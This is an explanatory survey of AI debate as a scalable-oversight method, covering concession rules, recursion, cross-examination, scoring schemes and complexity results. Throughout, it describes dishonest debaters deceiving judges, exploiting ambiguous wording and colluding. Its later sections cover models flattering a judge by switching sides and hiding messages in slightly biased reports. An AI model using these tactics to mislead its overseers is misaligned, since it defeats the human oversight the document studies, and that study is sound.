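The best-known early evidence for strong advocacy comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated questions about science-fiction stories, typically about 5,000 words long, that the judge could not read. One debater was assigned the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. They argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and a program marked which of their quotations matched the story. To make the debaters more persuasive, a model chose the best of 16 drafts for each turn.

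The table shows how often judges picked the correct answer. In consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These models are long out of date, but the study's analysis of mistakes is still useful. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of those debates and found that the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly in 67% of them and had not responded adequately to its opponent in 26%. Many of the judges' mistakes therefore came from weak arguments for the right side, as supporters of strong advocacy would expect.

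In an appendix, they list conceding as a frequent failure. The debater with the wrong answer conceded much more often than its opponent, which made judging easier and raised accuracy. They still tried to prevent concessions, pointing out that if a model always conceded when it had the wrong answer, the judge would be right 100% of the time, but the method would be useless on questions where the model did not know the answer itself. Accuracy would then depend on what the debaters already knew and would concede, rather than on how well the judge could weigh their arguments.

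They therefore tuned the prompts to make debaters more persuasive rather than to make judges more accurate. One prompt had the model confirm which answer it would defend before it started. Another told consultants to remind themselves in their private notes not to concede. When judges could ask questions, the prompt also told debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

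The prompts needed constant adjustment. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Concessions also became more common when a second model criticised each draft, because the criticism could include requests that the debater with the wrong answer could not meet. Khan and colleagues then told debaters they could ignore criticism that would compromise their argument. This kept the debate going, but it also let them disregard objections that might have been sound.

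Prompts alone did not always stop debaters from conceding. On general-knowledge and mathematics questions, debaters often could not build a convincing case for a wrong answer, and they conceded or pointed out the errors in their own solutions. Khan and colleagues preferred long stories partly because a debater could usually find a quotation to support either side.

The study did not compare the same debates with and without a ban on conceding, so it supports the ban only by inference, and one of its observations is evidence against it. When the researchers gave the debater with the wrong answer separate advice on how to deceive, accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. A concession is strong evidence that an answer is wrong if the model knows the right answer and has learned to be honest. The case for a ban is stronger when a model is mistaken or willing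 to deceive, but Khan and colleagues did not test deceptive models.

Some researchers have forbidden debaters to concede. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) told each debater, "You are not allowed to concede your answer", though debaters could still concede smaller claims and revise their arguments. Every debate used the same rules, so the experiment cannot show whether the ban helped. It varied only how much randomness there was in the debaters' replies and in the feedback they received.

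### Assigned and chosen sides

When experimenters assign opposite answers and forbid conceding, one debater has to defend a false answer. If models are bad at this, the experiment makes the judge's task look easier than it would be against a capable liar. If they are good at it, training them on the judge's verdict may reward them for deceiving people.

A debater arguing for a wrong answer may be lying, or it may believe the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate these cases. They asked four models the same moral and political questions several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave stable answers. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with a weaker model as judge.

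All four were more persuasive when they defended the position they had originally favoured. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a ban on conceding does less harm than one might fear, because a debater forced to argue against its beliefs would be at a disadvantage.

But the judge's own beliefs may also explain this result. The judge tended to pick the same side of a question whichever models were arguing, with an average agreement of 84.5% in debates where both sides spoke at once, and Carro and colleagues suggest that its beliefs played a substantial part. If the debaters held similar beliefs, they were also defending the judge's opinion whenever they defended their own. Some positions may also be easier to defend, which could explain both why a model favours them and why it wins with them. The study could not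 measure whether the judge was right, because the questions had no agreed answers.

In a second test, another model compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed. It tended to prefer arguments that went against the debater's beliefs, rating them clearer and more relevant. So a judge cannot count on insincere arguments looking worse.

Letting debaters choose their side may not solve the problem, because debaters who know what the judge thinks may flatter the judge instead of arguing sincerely. Carro and colleagues also let models choose a side after telling them that the judge held views opposed to their own. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to like. Without that description of the judge, they rarely departed from their original positions.

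The open format in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* lets only one debater, the protagonist, choose which answer to defend. The protagonist defends the answer it would have given if asked directly, and its opponent has to defend the other one. The opponent had to defend the wrong answer on most questions, because the protagonist's answer was correct on 88% of questions about a passage that the judge could not see, 84% of text questions without a hidden passage, and 71% of questions with images.

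When the protagonist was right, judges did slightly worse than they did with an unopposed consultant, because the forced opponent sometimes talked them out of the correct answer. The opponent helped when the protagonist was wrong. A judge who always agreed with the protagonist would have been right on 84% of the text questions but would have approved all of its mistakes. A forced opponent is useful because the judge does not know in advance which answers are mistakes.

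For this comparison, the researchers reused debates with assigned sides and picked out the debater whose assigned answer matched the one its model gave when asked directly. The results therefore show how well judges handle a model's sincere mistakes, but they cannot show how debaters would behave if they chose their own sides. The researchers suggest a future version in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer. If that happened, the judge would need some other source of objections.

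### What the judge has to be able to do

When debaters are forbidden to concede, the judge learns nothing from their refusal to do so. The ban therefore works only if better arguing on both sides helps the correct side more than the incorrect one.

Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. They gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers, R₁, and another for defending incorrect ones, R₂. When two copies of the same debater meet, the formula predicts that the correct side will win with probability

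1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

If the two ratings are equal, the judge is right half the time. If the correct side's rating is 200 points higher, the judge is right 76% of the time. If practice raised both ratings by 100 points, the judge's accuracy would not change.

In Khan and colleagues' debates, the correct side's advantage and the judge's accuracy both grew as the debaters became more persuasive, while more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* repeated the debate measurement on a wider range of tasks. The correct side had an advantage with every debater, but on questions without a hidden passage, that advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill. This weakens the case for advocacy on problems where the judge lacks the ability to follow an argument rather than access to a document.

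Features unrelated to an argument's merit can also sway judges. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments and, with the initial prompts, trusted made-up quotations as much as real ones. Carro and colleagues found that when debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found no significant difference between taking turns and speaking simultaneously, so this bias may depend on the judge or the questions.

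More argument can make a judge less accurate. In Khan and colleagues' study, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, fell significantly after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's did not. GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate when it saw the debates without quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could more easily make things up. It was much more accurate when it saw only the quotations the debaters had selected than when it saw their arguments as well.

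## The case for conceding weak points and arguing over the rest

If more argument can make a judge less accurate, debaters could leave the judge less to decide by conceding the points they expect to lose and arguing only over the rest. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives the fullest rules of this kind. It describes work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Christiano and Irving, who both took part, had also worked on the 2018 proposal.

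The group used people as stand-ins for AI debaters. An honest debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and a dishonest one defended a worse answer. One puzzle asked what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The group wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

The early debates, in which people could write whatever they liked, did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides often just repeated the most compelling parts of their case. The new rules required debaters to respond explicitly to every objection.

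### How a round works

At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round then has up to five steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, using two to four supporting claims. Each argument, including the statement it supports, can be up to 250 characters long.
2. Both debaters write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. They may object to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together.
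3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. If a debater has challenged any objections, one of them becomes the whole subject of the next round. This is *recursion*, and whoever wins the new round wins the debate.
5. If the debaters have conceded every objection, or have used up the agreed number of rounds, the judge decides the current round. Barnes and colleagues call this *arbitration*.

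In arbitration, the debater who made the objection wins if the judge decides that adding the objection makes the claim more accurate and helpful.

The debaters write simultaneously because the group worried about the advantages of going first or last. The group had also noticed that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack the other side's case than when they also built their own. It had not settled how to choose among several challenged objections, so it let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test harder.

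A debater who challenges an objection therefore takes a risk. The group describes such debaters as "happy to die on the hill" of whether the objection was correct.

### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Below, Alice is the honest debater and Bob is the dishonest one.

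| Round | Bob's claim | Alice's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are nine primes up to 20 | There are eight |
| 2 | There are five primes up to 10 | There are four |
| 3 | There are two primes between 5 and 10 | There is only one |

By the third round, the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. Of these, only 7 is prime, so Alice wins the round and the debate.

As in the debate about primes below 2⁴⁰, if the total is false, at least one of the counts added to get it must be false. If Bob says there are five primes up to 10, he must claim four between 11 and 20 to reach his total of nine. The second count is correct, so Alice concedes it and disputes the first.

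Bob could try to defend himself by saying that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, which would put two primes in the range. But he would then have counted 5 twice, and Alice could object that his counts do not add up. In the example, he has already ruled out this meaning under cross-examination.

Suppose that, in the example, Bob had conceded in the first round that there are only four primes up to 10. That correction would have become part of his argument, which would then contain two counts of four. These add up to eight, so his own argument would contradict his claim of nine. Adding conceded objections to the argument stops a debater from accepting a correction and then ignoring it.

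Conceding can also protect an honest debater. Suppose Alice had carelessly written that the four primes up to 10 are all odd, and Bob had objected that 2 is even. If she could not concede, Bob could make the next round about whether 2 is even, and she would lose the debate over a remark that didn't affect her answer. Conceding lets her correct the remark and keep her answer of four.

A ban on conceding would therefore do more damage here than in the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, where the judges read everything and could overlook a slip. When the last round decides the winner, any false statement that a debater has to defend could lose them the debate.

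### What both sides accept

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. If both debaters accept a statement, an honest debater accepts it, so the judge can take it as true. The judge should also rule against any debater who has clearly lied. They expected this to be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments.

The assumption that one debater is honest will sometimes be false, because both may lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that this does not change the best strategy. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, a debater does best by being honest, regardless of how the judge would treat two liars.

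They were less confident about training. A model that lies often at first may need some reward for lying less, and a judge who can only recognize complete honesty would not provide it. A commenter replied that if both debaters lie, the judge will probably catch the more blatant liar first, which would give debaters some reason to lie less.

Honest debaters can also be wrong. If copies of one model share a mistake, this rule tells the judge to treat it as settled.

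### A smaller question for the judge

The main argument for this approach is that concessions remove what is not in dispute, so the judge can read a single path through a large argument, as in the 2018 proposal. Suppose every argument contains four claims, and each claim needs its own argument with four more. The fifth level would then contain 1,024 claims. The judge would read at most five rounds of about 1,000 characters each and decide the debate on the last round. The debaters' objections and concessions determine which part of the argument the judge sees.

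The rules also give a debater with a sound overall case good reason to concede small mistakes in it, because whoever challenges an objection may have to win the whole debate on that objection.

The case for conceding weak points depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw in the other side's argument, which an obfuscated argument prevents. It also has little experimental support. Barnes and colleagues developed the rules mostly by debating among themselves, looking for failures and making changes. They did not compare debates with and without the option to concede, and in August 2020 Barnes was still looking for people to try to break the protocol. The evidence that conceding helps the judge is indirect and comes mainly from the problems the group saw in debates without these rules.

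### How to interpret a concession

If the debaters have conceded every objection before reaching the limit on rounds, Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that, more likely than not, the judge would have accepted each conceded objection after hearing a debate about it. The judge is also told to assume that there are no other obvious objections the judge would probably have accepted.

The group was "pretty sure" that these instructions were wrong. What the judge can infer from a concession depends on when debaters choose to concede, and they choose partly by predicting what the judge will infer.

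They give the example of a dishonest debater, again called Bob here, who has a 10% chance of winning. He has a reason to raise any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, even if the judge would probably reject it. Alice then has to compare his chance of winning a round about the objection with his chance of winning if she concedes it. The table adds invented figures.

| Bob's objection | Bob's chance if Alice challenges it | Bob's chance if Alice concedes it | Alice's better choice |
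|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but minor | 90% | 12% | Concede |
| Doubtful and minor | 30% | 12% | Concede |
| Doubtful and serious | 30% | 60% | Challenge |

Alice does best to concede both minor objections, although the judge would accept one 90% of the time and the other only 30% of the time. Her concession indicates that an objection does little damage, not that it is valid, so instructions to treat conceded objections as valid would be wrong about the second.

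Alice would be making a premature concession if she accepted the doubtful objection to avoid a risky round. The objection is probably false, so conceding it would also undermine the rule that the judge can trust whatever both debaters accept. A perfectly honest Alice would challenge the objection, but that would raise Bob's chance of winning from 12% to 30%. The rules can therefore penalize the honesty that the judge is supposed to assume.

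A challenge can mislead the judge too. Suppose Bob's objection has a 55% chance of succeeding if Alice challenges it, but conceding it would give Bob a 95% chance of winning the debate. Alice should challenge the objection even though the judge would probably accept it.

The judge's reading of concessions affects which objections Alice concedes. Suppose the judge follows the instructions and treats every conceded objection as probably valid, so that conceding either minor objection now gives Bob a 35% chance of winning. Alice still concedes the sound one, because challenging it would give him a 90% chance. But she now challenges the doubtful one, because that gives him only a 30% chance. Since she concedes only the sound objection, the judge is right to treat conceded objections as probably valid.

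If the judge instead treats concessions as unimportant, Alice can safely concede both minor objections, and the judge is right not to read much into her concessions. Either interpretation can therefore be accurate once the debaters expect it. Treating concessions as important makes them more informative, but it also raises Bob's chance of winning with a doubtful objection from 12% to 30%.

Silence is also hard to interpret. Suppose Alice has a 90% chance of winning when she notices a flaw in Bob's argument, and she would win a round about that flaw 80% of the time. If she objects, Bob will challenge her, because a 20% chance is better than the 10% he has now. Alice is better off saying nothing, so the judge never hears an objection that is probably valid. The judge's second instruction would then be wrong as well.

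### Paying for another round

By December 2020, the group had changed several of its rules. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a problem with randomly choosing which debater decides where to recurse. A dishonest debater could return to the same question every time it got to decide, keeping the debate from ever reaching a claim the judge could assess.

Their solution was *recursion payments*. At the end of each round, the debaters say whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score for another round. If only one is willing, that debater gives up the points and chooses the next topic. If both are willing, one of them is picked at random to do this. If neither is willing, the debate ends.

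Suppose a win is worth 100 points and each further round carries a 2-point penalty. If Bob has a 10% chance of winning, his expected prize is 10 points, and five rounds of stalling would cancel it out. But Alice could also lose 24 points if she needs twelve rounds to show that a claim is true. If the penalty were 10 points per round, she could lose 120 points and would do better to drop the claim, even if she were certain to win. The penalty has to be high enough to discourage stalling but low enough for an honest debater to defend a long argument.

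A debater can refuse to pay for another round without conceding. Bob may still dispute Alice's answer but decide that another round is not worth the cost. The judge must then choose between two competing answers without knowing whether either debater privately accepts the other's.

Barnes and Christiano also made it easier to accept an opponent's facts while disputing the conclusion. A dishonest debater can make several true statements that together give a misleading impression. An honest opponent cannot object to any one of them, so the new rules add to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can concede every statement and make this question the subject of the next round.

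Another change let debaters express uncertainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Alice says 98% while Bob says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the correct answer the higher probability, Bob wins 98% of the time, and Alice loses those debates because she was honest about her doubt.

Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters by how much the outcome favors one forecast over the other. When the claim is true, Bob gains

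log₂(0.9999 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.03 bits

over Alice. When it is false, Alice gains

log₂(0.02 ÷ 0.0001) ≈ 7.6 bits

over Bob. On average, Alice finishes about 0.12 bits ahead. This only works if training rewards debaters for their average score instead of for how often they win.

### Demski's questions about the judge

In *How should AI debate be judged?* (July 2020), Abram Demski argued that several simple rules for judges would give debaters the wrong incentives. One such rule is to support whichever answer seems more likely to be true. Under this rule, a debater may gain nothing by exposing an opponent's lie about a detail, because the opponent's answer can still be right.

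Another option is to rule against the first debater who says something false. Demski imagines two AIs debating the sum of a long list of numbers. One states a total and refuses to explain it, because every further claim would give its opponent something to attack. The other breaks its total into parts, as a good debater should, but this puts it at greater risk of losing. A harsh enough penalty for mistakes can therefore leave the judge with very little to check.

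Christiano replied that the judge should decide only the narrowest dispute. If debaters arguing about X disagree about Y, they should hold a shorter debate about Y, and the judge should ignore the disagreement about X. If nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume its author could have defended it in the time remaining. When no time remains, the judge should believe only what seems evident without further argument.

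A debater who explains its total would then beat one who does not, because the judge gives credit for unchallenged explanations. But Christiano acknowledged that even after training, silence would show only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. This conclusion is weaker than the one in the 2019 instructions, and it is consistent with Alice withholding a valid objection.

He also described a revision the group was working on. After settling Y, the debaters would return to X and make new arguments, and one of them might realize that it should concede. A debater would still be penalized for having made an indefensible claim about X, but it would no longer automatically lose the whole debate by losing one narrow dispute.

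Demski also worried about what happens when both debaters give the same answer. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, suggested having the judge estimate the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that each debater's answer is correct. The first debater would receive p₁ − p₂ and the second p₂ − p₁. If they agreed, both would get zero, so a debater would lose nothing by accepting the best answer. Demski objected that the debaters would learn nothing from such a debate. Kosoy replied that they would still have a reason to look for answers that scored above zero.

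### Should a concession cost the opponent anything?

Kosoy's scores always add up to zero, as they do in the 2018 proposal. Demski later argued that zero-sum scoring encourages a losing debater to keep fighting, and proposed a different system in which the judge would assess each reply as it came. If the reply succeeded, its author would gain one point and the opponent would lose two. A debater could concede at any time to avoid further losses.

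In his example, someone who has found a $100 bill asks what to do with it. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other points out that the person may have to move to a home that does not allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for their colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend could take the kitten and that the colleagues care too much about their health to eat doughnuts. The second concedes. Each AI has won one exchange and lost one, so both finish with −1.

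The larger penalty is there to discourage lies. Suppose Bob's argument has just failed and he can think of a false reply that will convince the judge for now. He gains one point immediately, but loses L points if Alice exposes the lie, which happens with probability q. On average, he gains

1 − Lq.

If L is 1, he does better to lie unless he is certain to be caught. If L is 2, he does better to lie only when Alice has less than a 50% chance of exposing him, and to concede otherwise.

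Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the same penalty could stop Alice from correcting a lie. Suppose Bob opens with a false claim. Alice gains a point by refuting it, but she loses two if he then persuades the judge with another lie. If he has more than a 50% chance of doing so, Alice's best move is to concede a claim she knows is false. Under zero-sum scoring, she would still have a reason to reply.

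Debaters may also collude. When a successful attack takes more points from the opponent than it gives the attacker, two debaters who keep attacking each other both end up with negative scores. They can avoid this by not challenging each other's claims, but then the judge would hear no objections. Demski compared the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better by cooperating than by taking turns hurting each other.

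Shah also made a more general objection: if every argument, true or false, has a reply that would convince the judge, the scores cannot distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones, however large the penalty. Honesty has an advantage only if some true arguments have no convincing false reply, or if such replies are hard to find. Demski agreed that he had given little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. He still thought convincing lies might be harder to find during training than honest replies, but accepted that the extra penalty would then probably be unnecessary.

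## The case for holding debaters to what they have said

Recursion narrows a debate to one small claim, but this helps the judge only if the claim means the same thing in the last round as in the first. A debater who can change the meaning never has to defend the weak part of its argument. People who see this as the main danger want rules that hold debaters to what they have said. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey called for such commitments in their mathematical study of debate. In one later training experiment, a critic agreed with a solution and then reversed itself.

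Barnes and colleagues found in their physics debates that recursion stopped the dishonest debater from changing the subject, but not from changing what its words meant.

### A claim with two meanings

Suppose Bob wants to prove a false conclusion, Y. He makes a claim, X, and says that X implies Y. X has two reasonable readings:

- X₁ is true but does not imply Y;
- X₂ implies Y but is false.

If Alice disputes X, Bob says he meant X₁. If she disputes the step from X to Y, he says he meant X₂. He has a good answer to either objection, so he can win whichever round she chooses. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

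One of their puzzles concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

An example with invented figures shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms and the bubble holds 20 litres of air, all below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so the iceberg displaces 90 litres, 70 with ice and 20 with air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 90 litres of ice are under water. The ice alone now displaces 20 litres more than before, but the ice and air together already displaced 90 litres, so the water level stays the same.

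If Alice disputes the increase, Bob can say that he meant the ice alone. If she disputes the spill, he can say that he meant the ice and the air.

Alice could ask Bob which meaning he intended, and that would be enough if there were only two, but Barnes and colleagues found many readings of "the displacement due to the iceberg". It could refer to volume or weight, for instance, or to displaced air as well as water. If Alice cannot rule them all out in the space she has, Bob will always have at least two left to switch between. She could instead point out that he has switched meanings, but the judge would then have to compare two rounds of argument about an unfamiliar concept, which did not work reliably in practice. The judge also cannot rule against everyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters sometimes are too.

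### Questioning an earlier copy

The group's solution was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that point. The opponent can later ask the copy a question of up to 200 characters, and the copy answers within the same limit. The copy's record of the debate ends at its own statement, so it has no information about which part of the argument the opponent later disputed. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge sees an answer only if the opponent quotes it.

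This is easy to do with language models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that developers can run several copies of a model, or query the same model without the debate's earlier messages in its context.

In the iceberg debate, Alice asks a copy of Bob whether "displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, she disputes the step from the increase in displacement to the spill. If it says both, she disputes the increase. If it rejects both readings, she rephrases the question, and if the answers are still evasive, she shows them to the judge.

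Bob can therefore settle on one meaning in advance, so that every copy gives the same answer, but then Alice will attack whichever part of his argument is false under that meaning. If he leaves the meaning open instead, Alice can show the judge two answers that contradict each other. The judge needs to know much less physics to recognize the contradiction than to evaluate the original argument.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that this was one of the things that made their form of debate feel much more promising. Barnes and colleagues also wrote that it seemed to help in practice, but gave no figures comparing debates with and without it.

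### A computation too long to write down

The theoretical argument for cross-examination concerns a computer program that runs for an enormous number of steps, say 2¹⁰⁰. Its memory at any moment is too long for the judge to read. Bob makes a false claim about how the program ends.

As in the debate about counting primes, Bob describes the halfway point and Alice disputes one of the two halves. If the judge could read a full description of the memory at each halfway point, 100 halvings would reduce the dispute to a single step. But Bob can give only a summary that would fit many different memory states.

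In the first round, Alice can handle this by comparing the halfway state that follows from the program's start with the one that would lead to Bob's ending, and asking him about a bit where they differ. She uses his answer to choose which half to dispute. But by later rounds, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all summaries. Each could fit an exponential number of states, so Alice cannot find the faulty half with a manageable number of questions.

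With cross-examination, Alice can question copies of Bob as he was at the start of the debate about any bit of memory at any moment. Barring exact ties, the copies will give one answer for each bit more often than the other. Together, these more common answers form a complete account of the computation, even though nobody has written it down. If the account begins with the true start and ends with Bob's false ending, at least one step in it must be wrong. The argument assumes that Alice, as a copy of the same model, knows how Bob's copies would answer, which lets her find the faulty step and steer the debate towards it.

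The judge then reads only the few bits that the step uses. If Bob gives the values from his account, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If he changes a value, Alice asks copies of Bob from the start of the debate the same question. Each copy has more than a 50% chance of giving the original value, so ten attempts will expose the contradiction with a probability of over 99.9%.

Barnes and colleagues concluded that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is probably larger. NEXP is the class of questions where a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

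Ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE because its transcript must be short enough for the judge to read. A computer with enough memory for one transcript can work out the best play by trying every line of argument in turn. Cross-examination rules out this shortcut because an earlier copy of Bob must give the same answer whatever happened later in the debate. Bob's answers must therefore be consistent across all possible debates, and a single transcript is too short to hold them all.

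Complexity theorists already knew of a similar effect in *multi-prover proofs*, where a verifier questions two provers who cannot communicate. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions that came before. To catch this, the verifier can ask one prover a series of questions, then ask the other a random one of them. The second prover does not know what else the verifier asked, so if the first has been adapting its answers, the two will sometimes disagree. The provers therefore do best to fix an answer to every possible question before the questioning starts. In 1990, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two such provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any correct "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP. In a debate, an earlier copy of the debater plays the second prover's role.

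### When computing power is limited

The NEXP result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class similar to NP in which the check may use randomness. With that limit, Alice cannot search 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a mistake, even if Bob is committed to every one.

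Barnes came across a small version of this while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirted farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the flaw. Cross-examination could have made the dishonest side stick to one version of the argument, but she would still have had to find its error.

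In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger ranked debate with cross-examination above plain debate because it reaches a higher complexity class under optimal play. One commenter objected that no physical machine could play optimally on problems this hard, so an argument about optimal play does not establish that any real model is safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, and that they had more trust in reinforcement learning algorithms proven to reach the best policy given unlimited model capacity, computing power and data.

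Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved a more modest result that accounts for limited computing power. One debater writes out a computation of T steps, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks it. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. Without cross-examination, the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses. With cross-examination, the judge's work depends on the length of a single question to a human, because their definition of cross-examination also lets the judge read only selected parts of the transcript.

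### Comparison with a commitment store

A commitment store holds debaters only to what they have said. If Bob has not said whether "displacement" includes the air, he can later give whichever answer suits him without contradicting anything in his store. Cross-examination also binds him to answers he has not yet given. An opponent can question a copy of him to bring out hidden commitments, like those in Walton's dialogue games, one at a time.

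A third option is to have the debaters write out their whole arguments before the debate begins.

| | Commitment store | Full written argument | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| What binds the debater | Its statements so far | Everything in its opening document | Its statements so far and the answers its copies would give |
| Can it choose a convenient meaning later? | Yes, if its statements left the meaning open | Yes, if the document left the meaning open | Only if its copies avoid giving a clear answer |
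| Longest argument it can cover | What the debaters can say in the debate | What a debater can write out | Exponentially long, if the debaters have unlimited computing power |
| Who can consult it | Anyone with the transcript | Anyone with the document | Anyone who can run the copy |
| Effect of a retraction | The store drops the statement | The original text remains | Earlier copies still give the old answer |

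A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested the written version, in which each debater quotes from the other's document. The reply was that this was close to how debate would probably run in practice, but would work only for arguments short enough to write down.

Such a document can still be far too long for the judge to read in full. In the protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.), Alice could write about a million steps. Bob would need 20 bits to point to one of them, and the judge would read those 20 bits and three more. The paper also calls this "cross-examination", although nobody questions a copy of a debater. It lists as an open question whether debates between real language models would need so little reading.

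A written record can also preserve the retractions that a commitment store erases. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format in which an AI agent revises a claim by adding a new version and leaving the old one in place. The format has not yet been tested, and it would not capture commitments the agent never expressed.

Holding a debater to its statements does not control which true statements it chooses to make. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is unsafe using evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge was not asked to consider.

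They study this in a protocol where a debater reports a probability at each step of a computation and the opponent can object to a report that is too inaccurate. They prove that a debater can shift every report slightly, in a direction that depends on the hidden message, and still win about as often as an honest debater. The information this passes to the judge grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift, until the judge could work out the whole message.

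As a partial remedy, they let the opponent also object to the average error over the last W reports. This can reveal a consistent bias √W times smaller than a check on one report can, so a window of 100 reports can reveal a bias a tenth of the size, but the judge has to do more checking. The result is purely mathematical, but it suggests that the record could be used for more than catching contradictions, since a series of statements can be misleading as a whole even if each one is acceptable.

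### Cross-examining people

Barnes and colleagues could not copy their human debaters, so they designed two substitutes.

The first was *backtracking*. If Bob answers a question about an earlier statement in a way that Alice did not expect, the debate returns to the round of that statement. Bob confirms his answer, and they replay the debate from there, with Alice free to make different moves. If they finish a debate without backtracking, each must have been able to predict the other's answers, which has the same effect as if both had committed to them at the start. But a losing debater could keep backtracking to avoid defeat, so the method depends on good faith.

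The second used teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and both can write notes hidden from the judge. If Alice suspects that Bob has tailored an answer to later events, she can challenge it. Bob's partner then reads the debate and notes up to the original statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. Alice's team wins the debate if the guess is correct.

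The group had not tested this version, and commenters soon found problems with it. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should challenge, even if it suspects nothing. A challenge also lets the challenger's partner read the whole debate, which could help the team in later rounds. If each debate allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team could use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

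One commenter proposed allowing only yes-or-no questions. Bob and his partner would both answer, and Alice would win if they disagreed. But she could then ask something so obscure that even an honest pair might disagree. If both were guessing, they would disagree half the time. A dishonest pair could protect itself by always answering "yes". Another commenter suggested reversing the question at random for one of them, so that one hears "Is the animal a dog?" and the other hears "Is the animal not a dog?" This would work only if the partners could not tell which version they had heard.

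By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had dropped the guessing. When a debater is cross-examined about a statement, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement answers the questions. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

### Copies of the same model

Copies cannot talk to one another, but they may still coordinate because they think alike. If they all arrive at the same false story, Alice can at least argue against a story that doesn't change. It would be worse if a copy could guess what happened later in the debate and tailor its answer to that. A commenter raised this possibility for human teams, and a language model may be better at predicting a copy of itself than a person is at predicting a teammate. Alice's question also gives the copy a clue, because she would hardly ask about the air in the iceberg unless it mattered. In a multi-prover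 proof, the verifier can choose questions at random to avoid giving such clues.

Copies may also know too little about each other. The argument about the long computation requires Alice to know how Bob's copies would answer. A commenter objected that two copies of a person given different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. One suggestion in reply was to build both debaters on a single model, so that they share its internal computations as well as its weights. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects more broadly that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and proposes proofs that need only one model.

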